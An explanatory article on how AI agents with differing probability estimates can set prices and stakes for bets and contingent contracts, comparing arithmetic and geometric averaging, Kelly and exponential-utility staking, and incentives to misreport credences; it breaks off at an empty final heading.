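# Setting the terms of bets and contracts between AI agents whose beliefs differ

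## The bet, the contract and what has to be agreed

Two agents who disagree about how likely something is can bet on it, and each can expect to come out ahead. If one thinks a shipment will probably arrive on time and the other thinks it will probably be late, the first can bet that it will be on time and the second that it will be late. The same disagreement can shape an ordinary commercial contract, in which the buyer pays less if the goods arrive late. The two beliefs do not settle the terms, because many prices suit both sides, some favoring one party and some the other, and the parties must also decide how much money to risk. Economists, statisticians and computer scientists have proposed various rules for setting the terms, from averaging the two probabilities to running a market. These rules differ in what they pay, in how easily a party can profit from misstating its belief, and in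 the sense in which they are fair.

Software may soon face the problem more often than people do. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents, meaning programs that search, negotiate and pay on someone's behalf, could sharply cut the cost of negotiating terms, writing contracts and checking compliance. More deals would then be worth attempting, and small ones could include tailor-made clauses about uncertain events, which people leave out because they take too long to draft. Agents already do some of this trading. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents running on the company's Claude models bought and sold belongings for 69 employees, striking 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without human intervention. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that agents are also negotiating supplier contracts. In *Decentralized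 Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026), language models bet against one another, each staking more the further it expects its own forecast to outscore the rest.

### A bet between 0.8 and 0.4

Suppose two agents, A and B, have 100 units of money each and disagree about how likely an event is. The probability an agent gives to the event is its credence. A's credence is 0.8 and B's is 0.4, so A will want to bet on the event and B against it. A stakes a units and B stakes b units. An agent loses its stake if the bet goes against it, and otherwise keeps it and wins the other agent's stake.

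The two stakes together imply a probability, the betting price:

p = a / (a + b)

The price of a bet is the probability at which the bet would be even. If A stakes 15 against B's 5, the price is 0.75. Someone on A's side with a credence of 0.75 would expect to win 5 three times in four and lose 15 one time in four, for an average gain of zero. Odds are another way to write the price. In *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions*, Aldous and Bruss (2023) take a racing bet of $7 at odds of 4 to 1 against, which wins $28 or loses $7, and rewrite it as the purchase of 35 contracts at 20 cents each. Each contract pays a dollar if the horse wins. The price is 7/(7 + 28), or 0.20.

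An agent's subjective gain is what it expects to gain from a deal, computed with its own credence. A expects 0.8b − 0.2a from the bet, and B expects 0.6a − 0.4b. If T stands for the whole pot, a + b, these simplify to:

A's subjective gain = (0.8 − p) × T

B's subjective gain = (p − 0.4) × T

Both are positive whenever the price lies between 0.4 and 0.8. More generally, Aldous and Bruss point out that any price between two differing credences looks favourable to both people.

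Adding the two lines gives 0.4 × T, and the price has dropped out. For a pot of a given size, then, the price only divides the expected gains. With a pot of 20 there are always 8 units to divide:

| Betting price | A stakes | B stakes | A's subjective gain | B's subjective gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 9 | 11 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.60 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 15 | 5 | 1 | 7 |

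A and B agree that they should bet. They have opposite interests about where in the range to settle.

These calculations assume that the agents' credences stay fixed while they deal. A cautious agent might instead treat the other's eagerness to bet as evidence and update its own credence. Chen, Liu and Wang (2018), in *Randomized Wagering Mechanisms*, describe fixed beliefs and full updating as two extremes, and judge that reality is closer to fixed beliefs because people do "agree to disagree".

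A further worry is whether the probability a language model states is a credence at all. One check is whether its stated probabilities are consistent with each other. If they are not, an opponent can make a Dutch book, a set of bets at those probabilities that profits whatever happens. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) reports such a test on GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, which gave 14 forecasts for each of 100 pairs of a stock and a date. The opponent's guaranteed profit averaged about 0.2 percent of the money staked and reached 1 percent in 6 of the 100 cases. Inconsistency on that scale matters little when two agents' credences are 0.4 apart, but it could matter if they disagree by only a percentage point or two.

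### How much to stake

Because the agents' budgets are limited, the price determines how large the pot can be. At a price of 0.5, both can stake their full 100, which makes a pot of 200. By their own beliefs, A expects to gain 60 and B expects to gain 20. At 0.6, A still stakes 100 but B stakes only 66.67, and each expects to gain 33.3. The total expected gain falls from 80 to 66.7 because part of B's money is no longer in the bet.

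If the agents are risk-neutral, they will bet everything, because they care only about expected money. A would put up its last unit even though, by its own credence, it has a one in five chance of ending with nothing. Most accounts of betting therefore assume some aversion to risk. *Representing Aggregate Belief through the Competitive Equilibrium of a Securities Market* (2013) uses the standard definition, in which an agent's utility for money is increasing and concave, so more money is always better, but each extra unit adds less utility than the one before.

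Two common rules specify how much an agent stakes. A Kelly bettor maximises the expected logarithm of its wealth. Halving its wealth lowers the logarithm as much as doubling it raises it, and losing everything sends the logarithm to minus infinity, so a Kelly bettor never stakes everything on an event it thinks might not happen. It also stakes more when the price is further from its credence. Aldous and Bruss approximate this by making the number of contracts proportional to the difference between price and credence.

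An agent with exponential utility is equally averse to a given gamble whatever its wealth. If it turns down a bet when it owns 100 units, it turns down the same bet when it owns 10,000. Its utility for an amount x is −exp(−x/t), where t is its risk tolerance. The larger t is, the larger the bets it will accept. Such agents can still bet with each other despite disliking risk. *Backward stochastic difference equations on lattices with application to market equilibrium analysis* (2023) includes a market of two agents with constant risk aversion, different beliefs and nothing at risk beforehand. In equilibrium they take equal and opposite positions purely because they disagree.

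### A contract that depends on the disagreement

The bet between A and B is a side bet, a payment that depends on an event and creates nothing else of value. Disagreement can also determine whether useful work gets done.

Let A be a supplier, B a buyer, and the event on-time delivery. The job costs the supplier 70. The buyer values the goods at 100 if they arrive on time and at 0 if they arrive late. The supplier's credence in on-time delivery is 0.8 and the buyer's is 0.4, as before. The supplier will not accept a fixed price below 70. The buyer expects a value of 0.4 × 100 = 40 and will pay at most that. No fixed price satisfies both, so the deal falls through, even though by the supplier's credence the goods have an expected value of 80 to the buyer, 10 more than they cost.

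Now suppose the buyer pays 95 if the goods are on time and nothing if they are late. The supplier expects 0.8 × 95 − 70 = 6. The buyer gains 5 if the goods are on time and loses nothing if they are late, so it expects 0.4 × 5 = 2, and both sign. This is a contingent contract, an agreement to trade or work in which some terms depend on an uncertain event. Any on-time payment between 87.5 and 100 would have worked, but within that range the parties have conflicting interests over the price, as the two bettors did.

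The contract can be split into a plain sale and a side bet on the delivery date. By the parties' own credences, the sale loses 30, since the buyer expects a value of 40 from goods that cost 70. The payment of 95, which depends on the delivery date, acts as a bet with a pot of 95. Because the parties' credences differ by 0.4, that bet is worth 38 to the two of them together. Subtracting the loss of 30 leaves a joint expected gain of 8, with 6 for the supplier and 2 for the buyer. A modest bonus for punctuality would not have saved the deal, because the on-time and late payments must differ by more than 75 before the bet outweighs the loss on the sale. A contract paying 87 on time and 7 late barely meets this condition, and each side expects to gain 1.

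People who teach negotiation know this device well. *It's a Bet!*, a psychology paper on how negotiators write such agreements, describes a contingent agreement as a bet that builds on the parties' differences. Harvard's Program on Negotiation, in *Try a Contingent Contract if You Can’t Agree on What Will Happen*, recommends it because the parties no longer have to agree on a forecast and can "live with" their differences. Pay tied to a company's share price is a familiar example. Ozzie Gooen, commenting on Linch's *Epistemic Trade* (2021), proposed "epistemic trade" as a name for every deal, bet or otherwise, that leaves both parties better off by their own beliefs. They may not both be better off in fact, since 0.8 and 0.4 cannot both be right.

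### What a good rule should do

A rule for setting the terms of these deals takes the agents' reports and returns a price and a stake for each agent. Much of the research on how to judge such rules is about wagering mechanisms, in which each participant states a probability and puts up some money, and an operator redistributes the money once the outcome is known. Four tests from that research apply just as well to a bet or contract between two agents.

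The most basic requirement is willingness to take part, which economists call individual rationality: an agent should not expect to lose by taking part. Chen and colleagues define it using the agent's own credence. Whatever the others report, the agent must be able to make some report that gives it a subjective gain of zero or more. A price of 0.85 would fail this requirement for A, and a fixed price of 70 would fail it for the buyer.

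An efficient rule leaves no further deal that both sides would want. Suppose A and B are risk-neutral and a rule has them bet 10 against 10. Each still has 90 units and would make the same bet again, so the rule is not efficient. A bet of 100 against 66.67 is efficient, because A has nothing left to stake. Freeman, Pennock and Vaughan (2017) showed in *The Double Clinching Auction for Wagering* that the existing wagering rules that rewarded honest reports were inefficient, leaving agents with a good deal of money unstaked when more betting would have suited everyone.

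A separate test of a rule is whether it is truthful, meaning that no agent can raise its subjective gain by reporting a false credence. Chen and colleagues distinguish a weak form, in which an honest report does at least as well as any other, from a strict form, in which it does better than every other. The temptation to lie comes from the division of the pot. A wants a low price, so if its report affects the price, it has a motive to claim less confidence than it has. Aldous and Bruss call a bet at the midpoint of two credences a "gentleman's bet", and add in a footnote that someone who was not a gentleman might consider misstating the probability. In *Even Odds*, a forum post about two-person bets, a character who knows that the other bettor's probability is high plans to name one just below it, whatever he actually believes.

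Finally, under a budget-balanced rule the payments sum to zero, so no outsider pays or profits. Su's *Risk-Free Betting on Different Beliefs* shows how an outsider might profit. Alice gives the 49ers a 5/8 chance of winning the Super Bowl, and Bob gives their opponents, the Ravens, a 3/4 chance. A middleman offers each of them a bet that risks $3 to win $2 on the team they favour. Alice expects to gain 12.5 cents and Bob 75 cents, so both accept. The middleman collects $3 from the loser, pays $2 to the winner and keeps $1 whoever wins. If Alice and Bob had bet directly with a pot of $5, they would have shared that dollar too, and their subjective expected gains would have totalled $1.875. Many results need only a weak form of budget balance, under which the operator may keep a surplus but never has to add money.

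Freeman and colleagues proved that no wagering rule can pass all four tests, even with the weak forms of truthfulness and budget balance, if its payments depend only on the reports, the wagers and the outcome. Chen and colleagues later found rules that pass all four by adding a lottery to the payments, so the agents must accept some extra risk.

A rule can do well on these tests and still look unfair. At a price of 0.41, both A and B are willing to bet, but A expects to gain 39 times as much as B does. One idea of fairness is equal subjective gain. Halmeš, in *Jakub Halmeš's Shortform*, built a small calculator on this principle. If Alice gives an event 20 percent and Bob gives it 40 percent, she stakes $100 against his $42.86 that it won't happen, and each expects to gain $14.29. Another idea comes from bargaining theory, which starts from the disagreement point (what each side gets if no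 deal is made), considers every pair of gains the two could reach from there, and picks one by a stated principle. The chosen pair, called a bargaining solution, need not give the two sides equal gains. Fairness can also mean the absence of envy, so that neither agent, judging by its own credence, would rather have the other's side of the deal.

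## Setting the price at an average of the two credences

The simplest way to set the price is to average the two credences. The average of A's 0.8 and B's 0.4 is 0.6, and at that price each agent expects to gain a fifth of the pot, as shown in the earlier table. The method works for any two credences. If P is the higher credence, Q the lower and p the price, the expected gains are equal only when P − p = p − Q, which gives p = (P + Q)/2, the arithmetic mean.

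### Averaging odds instead of probabilities

Many bettors think in odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen. A's credence of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and B's 0.4 to odds of 0.4/0.6 = 0.67. The price of a bet can also be expressed as odds, which equal a/b, the amount A stakes for each unit it could win.

The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product. For the two agents' odds it is √(4 × 2/3) = 1.63, which converts to a price of 1.63/2.63 = 0.62. Forecasters usually get the same figure by averaging the logarithms of the odds, which they call log-odds or logit averaging.

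Taking the arithmetic mean of the odds sets different terms depending on whether the agents bet on an event or on its opposite. If the event is on-time delivery, the agents could equally well bet on late delivery, to which A gives 0.2 and B gives 0.6. A sound rule should set the same terms either way, so the prices of "on time" and "late" should add up to 1.

| Rule | Price of "on time" | Price of "late" | Sum |
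|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of the credences | 0.600 | 0.400 | 1 |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 0.620 | 0.380 | 1 |
| Arithmetic mean of the odds | 0.700 | 0.467 | 1.167 |

Under the last rule, A stakes 70 percent of the pot if the agents word the bet as "on time" and 53 percent if they word it as "late", so they would haggle over the wording. The geometric mean of the credences has a similar fault, since it gives 0.566 for "on time" and 0.346 for "late", which sum to 0.912. Dividing each by the sum fixes this and gives 0.620 for "on time" again, because the rescaled geometric mean of the credences is the same rule as the geometric mean of the odds.

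One argument for the geometric mean is that it is the only price that improves on each side's worst acceptable terms by the same factor. A breaks even if it stakes 4 to win 1, and B breaks even if A stakes 0.67 to win 1. At the geometric mean, where the odds are 1.63, A stakes 1.63 instead of 4 and B can win 1.63 instead of 0.67, so each side's terms are better than its worst by a factor of 2.45. At the arithmetic price of 0.6, where the odds are 1.5, the factor is 2.67 for A and 2.25 for B.

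Both means split something equally between the two sides, but other quantities could be equalised instead. An investor might want each side to expect the same return on its stake, which happens at a price of 0.571, where A and B both expect to make 40 percent. With a pot of 100, moving the price from 0.60 to 0.62 shifts 2 units of expected gain from A to B, and moving it from 0.60 to 0.571 shifts about 3 units from B to A. When credences are this moderate, the choice among these prices hardly justifies a long negotiation.

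### A fair price and a best estimate

Chris Hibbert's *Fair betting odds and Prediction Market prices* describes a betting system built by Daniel Reeves, in which two people who disagree each submit a probability and the system sets the price at the arithmetic mean. Reeves chose this price because both sides then expect the same gain, which he thought fairness requires. Hibbert agreed that this makes a bet fair, but pointed out that people who revise their credences by the rules of probability would combine their opinions differently. He thought the right method was to take the geometric mean of the odds. For credences of 0.3 and 0.8, the arithmetic mean gives 0.55 and the geometric mean of the odds gives 0.57. Hibbert thought this difference mattered little, but he expected a noticeable one when either estimate was above 95 percent or below 5 percent.

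In the discussion, Hibbert gave an extreme case in which Ann gives an event a probability of 0.3 and Bob gives it 0.999. At the arithmetic price, about 0.65, each expects to gain about 35 cents for every dollar in the pot. At the geometric price, about 0.95, Ann expects to gain 65 cents per dollar and Bob less than 5.

Hibbert was uneasy about the arithmetic price because it barely changes when Bob, already confident, becomes much more so. Suppose Bob's credence rises from 0.99 to 0.999999. He now thinks his chance of being wrong is one in a million instead of one in a hundred, which implies that he has far better information, yet the arithmetic price moves only from 0.645 to 0.65. The geometric price moves from 0.867 to 0.998, but it divides the gains perversely, because the surer Bob becomes, the less he expects to gain from a bet of a given size. His expected gain falls from 12 cents per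 dollar of pot to about a seventh of a cent. Hibbert accepted that the geometric price would divide the gains very unequally.

Hibbert and Reeves were answering different questions. Reeves wanted a price that divides the expected gains fairly between two people who keep their opinions, while Hibbert wanted to know what an outsider should believe after hearing both. Some examples that Reeves and Bethany Soule contributed to the discussion show that a fair price can be a poor guide to what an outsider should believe.

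In one example, Alice and Bob each draw ten balls from an urn to estimate the share of red balls. With the numbers changed slightly, one draws eight red balls and reports 0.8, and the other draws four and reports 0.4. Together they have drawn 12 red balls out of 20, so the best estimate is 0.6, the arithmetic mean. In another example, they want to know whether every ball in an urn is red. Alice draws several red balls and thinks it likely, but Bob draws a blue one and reports zero. The right answer is zero, which is the geometric mean of their estimates but not the arithmetic mean. In the last example, an urn holds two balls, and there is a 25 percent chance that both are red. Alice and Bob each draw a red ball, put it back and raise their estimate to 50 percent. Anyone who knew about both draws would say two-thirds, but any average of their two estimates is still 50 percent.

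The best estimate therefore depends on how the agents formed their opinions. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) works this out for rules that multiply each agent's log-odds by a weight and add the results. With weights of one half, the rule is the geometric mean, which is exactly right if both agents are repeating the same evidence. It is also right if both agents report log-odds twice as large as their evidence warrants. If they start from even odds and see separate, independent evidence, they should simply add their log-odds. For 0.8 and 0.4 that gives 0.73. For 0.8 and 0.6 it gives 0.86, which is higher than either credence. An agent at 0.8 would refuse to bet on the event at 0.86, so the best estimate can't serve as the price.

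Evidence from actual forecasts does not settle which mean is better. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) compares ways of averaging several forecasts that an AI system makes of the same question. Under a common squared-error score, the arithmetic mean is guaranteed to score at least as well as the individual forecasts do on average. Log-odds averaging has no such guarantee and did not consistently beat the arithmetic mean, but it was more robust when a run failed. If the system's forecasts are around 95 percent and one run in five fails and returns 50 percent, the arithmetic mean drops by about 9 percentage points and the log-odds mean by about 4.

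Two agents who only want to bet don't need to resolve any of this. They need a price between their credences, and they can wait for the outcome to show what is true. An operator who publishes the price as a forecast has more reason to resolve it. Hibbert suspected that prediction markets might be less reliable above 90 percent and below 10 percent partly because bettors have little incentive to push prices towards 0 or 1.

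### Odds as an exchange rate

The problem with averaging odds arithmetically has a counterpart in currency trading called Siegel's paradox. Suppose a euro will be worth either $1.00 or $1.50 next year, with equal chances. A trader who counts in dollars averages the two and gets $1.25 per euro. A trader who counts in euros expects a dollar to be worth either 1 euro or 0.67 euros, which averages to 0.83 euros per dollar, or $1.20 per euro. The two traders arrive at different prices for a future exchange even though they share the same forecast and method.

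Mallahi-Karai and Safari (2018), in *Future Exchange Rates and Siegel's Paradox*, list three conditions that a rule for combining two rates should meet. The order of the rates should not matter. If one currency is redenominated, say from euros into cents, the answer should change by the same factor. And if both rates are inverted, to give euros per dollar, the answer should be inverted too. Only the geometric mean meets all three conditions, and in the example it gives $1.22.

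To prove this, let x and y be the logarithms of the two rates, and let h(x, y) be the logarithm of the rule's answer minus the average of x and y. Redenomination adds the same constant to x and y, and by the second condition it leaves h unchanged. Subtracting x + y from each turns (x, y) into (−y, −x), so h(x, y) = h(−y, −x). By the third condition, reversing both signs reverses the sign of h, so h(−y, −x) = −h(y, x). By the first condition, the order doesn't matter, so −h(y, x) = −h(x, y). Therefore h(x, y) = −h(x, y), which means h(x, y) is zero and the logarithm of the rule's answer is the average of x and y.

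Betting odds are a kind of exchange rate. A gives up money it would have if the event doesn't happen in return for money it will have if it does, and a/b is the rate at which it trades them. Betting on the opposite event inverts the rate. News is the counterpart of redenomination. When both agents learn something and agree on how strongly it supports the event, Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence, multiplies both their odds by the same number. The second condition then requires the price to change by that factor too.

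The arithmetic mean of the credences fails this condition. Suppose A and B learn something that is twice as likely if the shipment is on schedule. Their odds double to 8 and 1.33, and their credences rise to 0.889 and 0.571. Averaging the new credences gives a price of 0.730, while updating the old price of 0.6 on the same news gives 0.75. The geometric mean of the odds gives 0.766 either way. The discrepancy is harmless for one bet, but two agents who plan to reprice a contract as news comes in would need to specify whether they average or update first.

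A group that acts on its average credence can lose money because of the discrepancy. Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014), in *Groupthink*, imagine a company board split into two equal blocs over the prospects of an anvil factory and a balloon factory. One bloc gives the anvil factory a 2/3 chance of success and the balloon factory 1/3, and the other reverses these figures. The board bets on the arithmetic mean of its members' credences. A stockbroker offers it a $20,000 bet that pays $37,000 if exactly one factory succeeds. Every member puts the chance of that at 5/9, so the board accepts, expecting to make about $560. A year later, the board learns whether the anvil factory succeeded. Its average credence that the balloon factory will succeed is still one half, so it also pays $18,000 for a bet that returns $37,000 exactly when the first bet loses. It has now paid $38,000 and will get back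 $37,000 whether or not the balloon factory succeeds.

The geometric mean would have prevented this. If the board applies it to the four possible combinations of success and failure and rescales the results, each combination gets a probability of 1/4. The chance that exactly one factory succeeds is then 1/2, and the board turns down the first bet. But every member of the board believes that the chance is 5/9, so the group's credence contradicts a unanimous opinion. Russell and colleagues prove that, for a group of two, no rule that treats the members alike and updates consistently on new evidence will always preserve their agreement. The stockbroker can exploit partners who pool their money and need a single credence to invest it, but not two opponents in a bet, since each acts on its own credence.

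### The geometric mean as a market price

The geometric mean also arises without anyone setting out to average. If A and B are exponential-utility agents who can bet as much as they like at a given price, it gives the price at which both want the same pot.

An agent with credence P and risk tolerance t, betting on the event at price p with a pot of T, wins (1 − p)T if it happens and loses pT if it does not. It will enlarge the pot until a further unit adds nothing to its expected utility, which happens when

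P(1 − p) × exp(−(1 − p)T/t) = (1 − P)p × exp(pT/t)

Rearranging this gives the pot it wants:

T = t × (log-odds of P − log-odds of p)

The agent on the other side, with credence Q and tolerance s, wants T = s × (log-odds of p − log-odds of Q). The two pots are equal when

log-odds of p = (t × log-odds of P + s × log-odds of Q) / (t + s)

This average is the geometric mean of the odds, with each agent weighted by its risk tolerance. Anthropelos and Kardaras (2014), in *Equilibrium in Risk-Sharing Games*, prove the general version for any number of agents and any set of possible outcomes. They also show that the rule is efficient, meaning that no other deal could give the agents a larger total gain.

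If A and B each have a risk tolerance of 100, the price is 0.62 and the pot is 89.6. A stakes 55.6 to win 34.0. A expects to gain 16.1 units of money and B expects to gain 19.7, but both dislike the risk, so A would accept a guaranteed payment of 8.6 in place of its side of the bet, and B would accept 9.8.

When the agents' risk tolerances differ, the price moves towards the credence of the more tolerant agent. If A's tolerance is 300 and B's stays at 100, the price rises to 0.72 and the pot to 134. A stakes more money on worse terms, and its side of the bet is now worth 5.7 in certain money, against 20.8 for B. The more tolerant agent keeps buying until the price is close to its own credence, which leaves most of the gain to the other agent.

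The agents can reach this price by trading, without anyone calculating it. *Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets* (2022) models traders who trade one after another with a market maker, a dealer who always quotes a price. It finds that if everyone has exponential utility, the price settles at a risk-adjusted geometric mean of all the participants' beliefs, including the market maker's. If the traders are risk-neutral, the price may never settle. The market price also passes the relabelling test. *Representing Aggregate Belief through the Competitive Equilibrium of a Securities Market* notes that replacing every credence with its complement changes a price of p to 1 − p.

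The result depends heavily on the agents' attitude to risk. The geometric mean is the natural price for agents with exponential utility, whereas two Kelly bettors would settle on an arithmetic mean weighted by wealth. The geometric mean can be the market price without being fair. In the example with unequal risk tolerances, B's side was worth more than three times as much as A's.

### What a false report gains

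All these averages assume that the agents report their real credences, but the agents have a strong incentive to lie. A later comment under Hibbert's post admits that the argument for the arithmetic mean sweeps the question of incentives "under the rug". In an example from *Cheating at Bets with the Even Odds Algorithm*, Artem thinks the chance of rain is 80 percent and Baani thinks it is 60 percent. They bet at the arithmetic mean, and neither will stake more than $10. If both are honest, the price is 0.70, Artem stakes $10 against Baani's $4.29, and each expects to gain $1.43.

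Suppose instead that Artem waits for Baani to name her figure and then says 65 percent. The price falls to 0.625, and he stakes $10 against her $6. By his real credence, his expected gain is now $2.80, almost twice as much as before. Baani's expected gain drops to 40 cents. She should still take the bet, and she cannot tell from its terms that she has been cheated.

If Artem had gone further and claimed to be barely above 60 percent, he would have expected about $3.33 and left Baani with next to nothing. A is just as tempted to lie. If both agents stake as much as the price allows, A expects 33.3 when it reports 0.8 and almost 66.7 when it reports slightly more than B's 0.4. The lie improves A's price without shrinking the bet, so A has no reason to stop short of B's figure.

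An agent that does not know the other's credence must be more careful when shading its report. If A shades its report to 0.55 and B shades its own to 0.65, A no longer appears more confident than B, and the agents miss a profitable bet. Some rules keep the arithmetic mean as the price but remove the motive to lie by shrinking the stakes as the reported credences approach each other.

How agents lie depends on what they use the average for. A bettor moves its report towards the other side's to get a better price. Partners who will act together on the average have the opposite motive. *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (2024) shows this for people who share the same goals and attitude to risk but disagree about the odds. Each partner wants the group to act on its own credence, so it exaggerates to pull the average towards that credence. If A and B had to invest jointly based on the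 arithmetic mean of their reports, A would report 1 and B would report 0, and they would invest as if the probability were 0.5, which neither believes.

### Misreporting when the stakes respond

Under the market rule for exponential-utility agents, reporting a lower credence reduces the price A pays, but it also shrinks the pot, because the rule gives A the bet that an agent with the reported credence would want. The smaller pot limits how far A will understate its credence, but a small understatement always benefits A. If A reports truthfully, it gets the pot it likes best at the resulting price, so a slightly smaller pot is almost as good for it, and the slightly lower price saves it money on every remaining unit.

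Anthropelos and Kardaras prove this in general. They assume that the agents have agreed to apply the market rule to whatever credences they report, and they work out each agent's best report given the others' reports. This report matches the agent's real credence only when the agent has nothing to gain from trading.

The table shows what this means for A and B when each has a tolerance of 100. The last two columns give the certain amount of money that each agent's side of the bet is worth to it, judged by its real credence.

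| | A reports | B reports | Price | A stakes | B stakes | Worth to A | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 56 | 34 | 8.6 | 9.8 |
| Only A shades | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 32 | 27 | 11.9 | 4.3 |
| Both shade | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 27 | 17 | 6.5 | 7.1 |

If A alone shades its report, it gains 3.3 and B loses 5.5. If both do, neither can gain by changing its report, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The price is then close to what honest reports would have given, because the two lies move it in opposite directions. But the pot is half as large, and both agents are worse off than if they had told the truth. Both would like to double the bet at that price, but either one would undo that agreement by shading its report again.

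The incentive to misreport remains even when each agent knows the other's real credence, because each agent's report can still move the price. Neither agent can easily call off the deal by accusing the other of lying, since a credence is a matter of opinion and Anthropelos and Kardaras think it would be unreasonable to object on that basis. They also find that when two agents are equally risk-tolerant, neither will report less than half its real credence in any outcome in equilibrium, so A would never report less than 0.4.

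The loss from shading grows with the disagreement, so it is largest for the agents who should have the most to gain from betting. In one example, two agents each have a risk tolerance of 1, and one puts the average value of an uncertain quantity at β while the other puts it at −β. With honest reports, each gains β²/2, which has no upper limit. With strategic reports, neither gains much more than 1, however far apart their estimates are, because neither will risk losing more than the other's risk tolerance.

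Strategic reporting reduces trade less when more agents take part. Anthropelos (2012), in *The Effect of Market Power on Risk-Sharing*, studies a related model in which agents care about the average and variance of their wealth. If n agents are equally averse to risk, strategic reporting leaves prices unchanged but cuts the volume of trade by a fraction 1/n. The loss is greatest with two agents, at half the volume, and falls to a tenth with ten. It approaches zero in a large market because no single report moves the price by much.

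When tolerances differ, shading can help the more tolerant agent. Suppose A does not mind risk at all and has enough money to cover any stake, while B's tolerance is still 100. With honest reports, the price would be 0.8, which is A's credence, so A would gain nothing and B's side would be worth 33.5. With strategic reports, the price is 0.60, A gains 16.2, and B's side is worth 8.3. Anthropelos and Kardaras prove that, whatever the two agents believe, an agent that is tolerant enough of risk does better when both sides shade than when both are honest, and the cautious agent bears the whole loss. As the other agent's tolerance grows without limit, the cautious agent's shading stops making a difference, because it wants the bet too much to hold out for a better price. A large company's agent bargaining with a small supplier's could be the tolerant one, and would then have little interest in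 a rule that made both report honestly.

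## Kelly stakes for long-run growth

A Kelly bettor stakes a share of its wealth, so its bets grow when it wins and shrink when it loses, unlike those of an agent with exponential utility. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who gets the results of baseball games over a private wire while he can still bet on them at even money. Some of the messages are wrong. If the gambler stakes all he has every time, his expected capital is as high as it can be, but the first wrong message leaves him broke. Kelly looked instead for the share that makes capital grow fastest over a long run of bets.

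### The stake for one bet

Suppose an agent with credence P can bet on an event at a price p below P, and stakes a fraction f of its wealth. Each unit staked wins (1 − p)/p units. Counting the agent's present wealth as 1, the expected logarithm of its wealth after the bet is

G = P × ln(1 + f(1 − p)/p) + (1 − P) × ln(1 − f)

Raising f increases the first term and lowers the second. The two effects balance when

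P(1 − p) / (p + f(1 − p)) = (1 − P) / (1 − f)

Solving for f gives the Kelly stake:

f = (P − p) / (1 − p)

An agent whose credence Q is below the price p bets against the event and stakes (p − Q)/p of its wealth. If the messages on Kelly's wire are right 80 percent of the time, a gambler betting at even odds should stake 60 percent of his capital on each one.

The logarithm appears because winnings compound. Each bet multiplies the gambler's capital by some number, and taking logarithms turns the product of these numbers into a sum, whose average per bet converges to G. A gambler who maximises G will therefore, with probability one, eventually get ahead of anyone who always stakes a different fraction, and stay ahead.

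The Kelly stake multiplies the agent's wealth by P/p if the event happens and by (1 − P)/(1 − p) if it does not. Kelly noticed that a gambler can get the same result without looking at the price, by putting a share P of his money on the event and the rest against it. At a price of 0.6, A would put 80 on the event and 20 against. The 80 returns 133.3 if the event happens, and the 20 returns 50 if it does not, the same as if A had staked 50 to win 33.3. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) says such an agent should "bet its beliefs".

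### Trading until neither wants more

Now let A, with wealth w and credence P, bet against B, with wealth v and credence Q. If the event happens, A will have wP/p and B will have vQ/p. The bet only moves money between them, so these amounts must add up to what they had before:

wP/p + vQ/p = w + v

p = (wP + vQ) / (w + v)

The price is the average of the two credences, weighted by wealth. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) proves that the same rule holds for any number of Kelly bettors. The table gives the terms for A and B when they are equally rich and when A has three times as much money as B. The last two rows show the guaranteed payment that each agent would accept in place of its side of the bet.

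| | Both have 100 | A has 300, B has 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| A stakes | 50 | 100 |
| B stakes | 33.3 | 42.9 |
| A's subjective gain | 16.7 | 14.3 |
| B's subjective gain | 16.7 | 42.9 |
| A's expected log growth | 0.092 | 0.026 |
| B's expected log growth | 0.081 | 0.192 |
| Worth to A | 9.6 | 7.8 |
| Worth to B | 8.4 | 21.2 |

Neither agent wants to bet more at these prices. An extra unit of money raises the logarithm of an agent's wealth in inverse proportion to that wealth. In the first column, A will have 133.3 if the event happens and 50 if not, so it values an extra unit at 0.8/133.3 = 0.006 if the event happens and 0.2/50 = 0.004 if not. A would bet more only at a price below 0.006/(0.006 + 0.004) = 0.6. B will have 66.7 if the event happens and 150 if not, which gives the same two values, so it would bet more only at a price above 0.6. The bet is therefore efficient,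 and it is also budget-balanced because A and B pay only each other.

Each agent's expected log growth equals the relative entropy between its credence and the price, a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are:

P × ln(P/p) + (1 − P) × ln((1 − P)/(1 − p))

If A's credence is 0.8 and the price is 0.6, A's expected log growth per bet at the Kelly stake is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4) = 0.092. Expected growth is zero when the price equals the agent's credence and rises as the gap between them widens.

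### When one side is richer

With 300 units instead of 100, A moves the price closer to its own credence, and its side of the bet is worth 7.8 instead of 9.6. B has the same amount of money as before but gains two and a half times as much.

One defence of this outcome is that the rule treats every unit of money alike. If A split itself into three agents with 100 units each and the same credence, together they would make the same bet that A makes now. Neither agent would prefer the other's side of the bet, either. To take B's side, A would have to bet against an event it thinks likely, at a price it considers too low. But the rule does not treat the agents alike, and A may object to taking the price as given when B has nobody else to bet with. If the two agents bargained over the same logarithmic gains, they could settle on other terms.

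People who want the price to express a group's opinion have a different complaint. *Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026) describes a model by Bouchaud and Farmer in which agents who never stop disagreeing keep trading on their beliefs. The price reflects the wealth-weighted average of those beliefs instead of the plain average. Because wealth multiplies, successful bold bets make a few agents extremely rich, and the gap between the two averages grows. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the rich agents earned their influence by forecasting well.

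### Wealth as credibility

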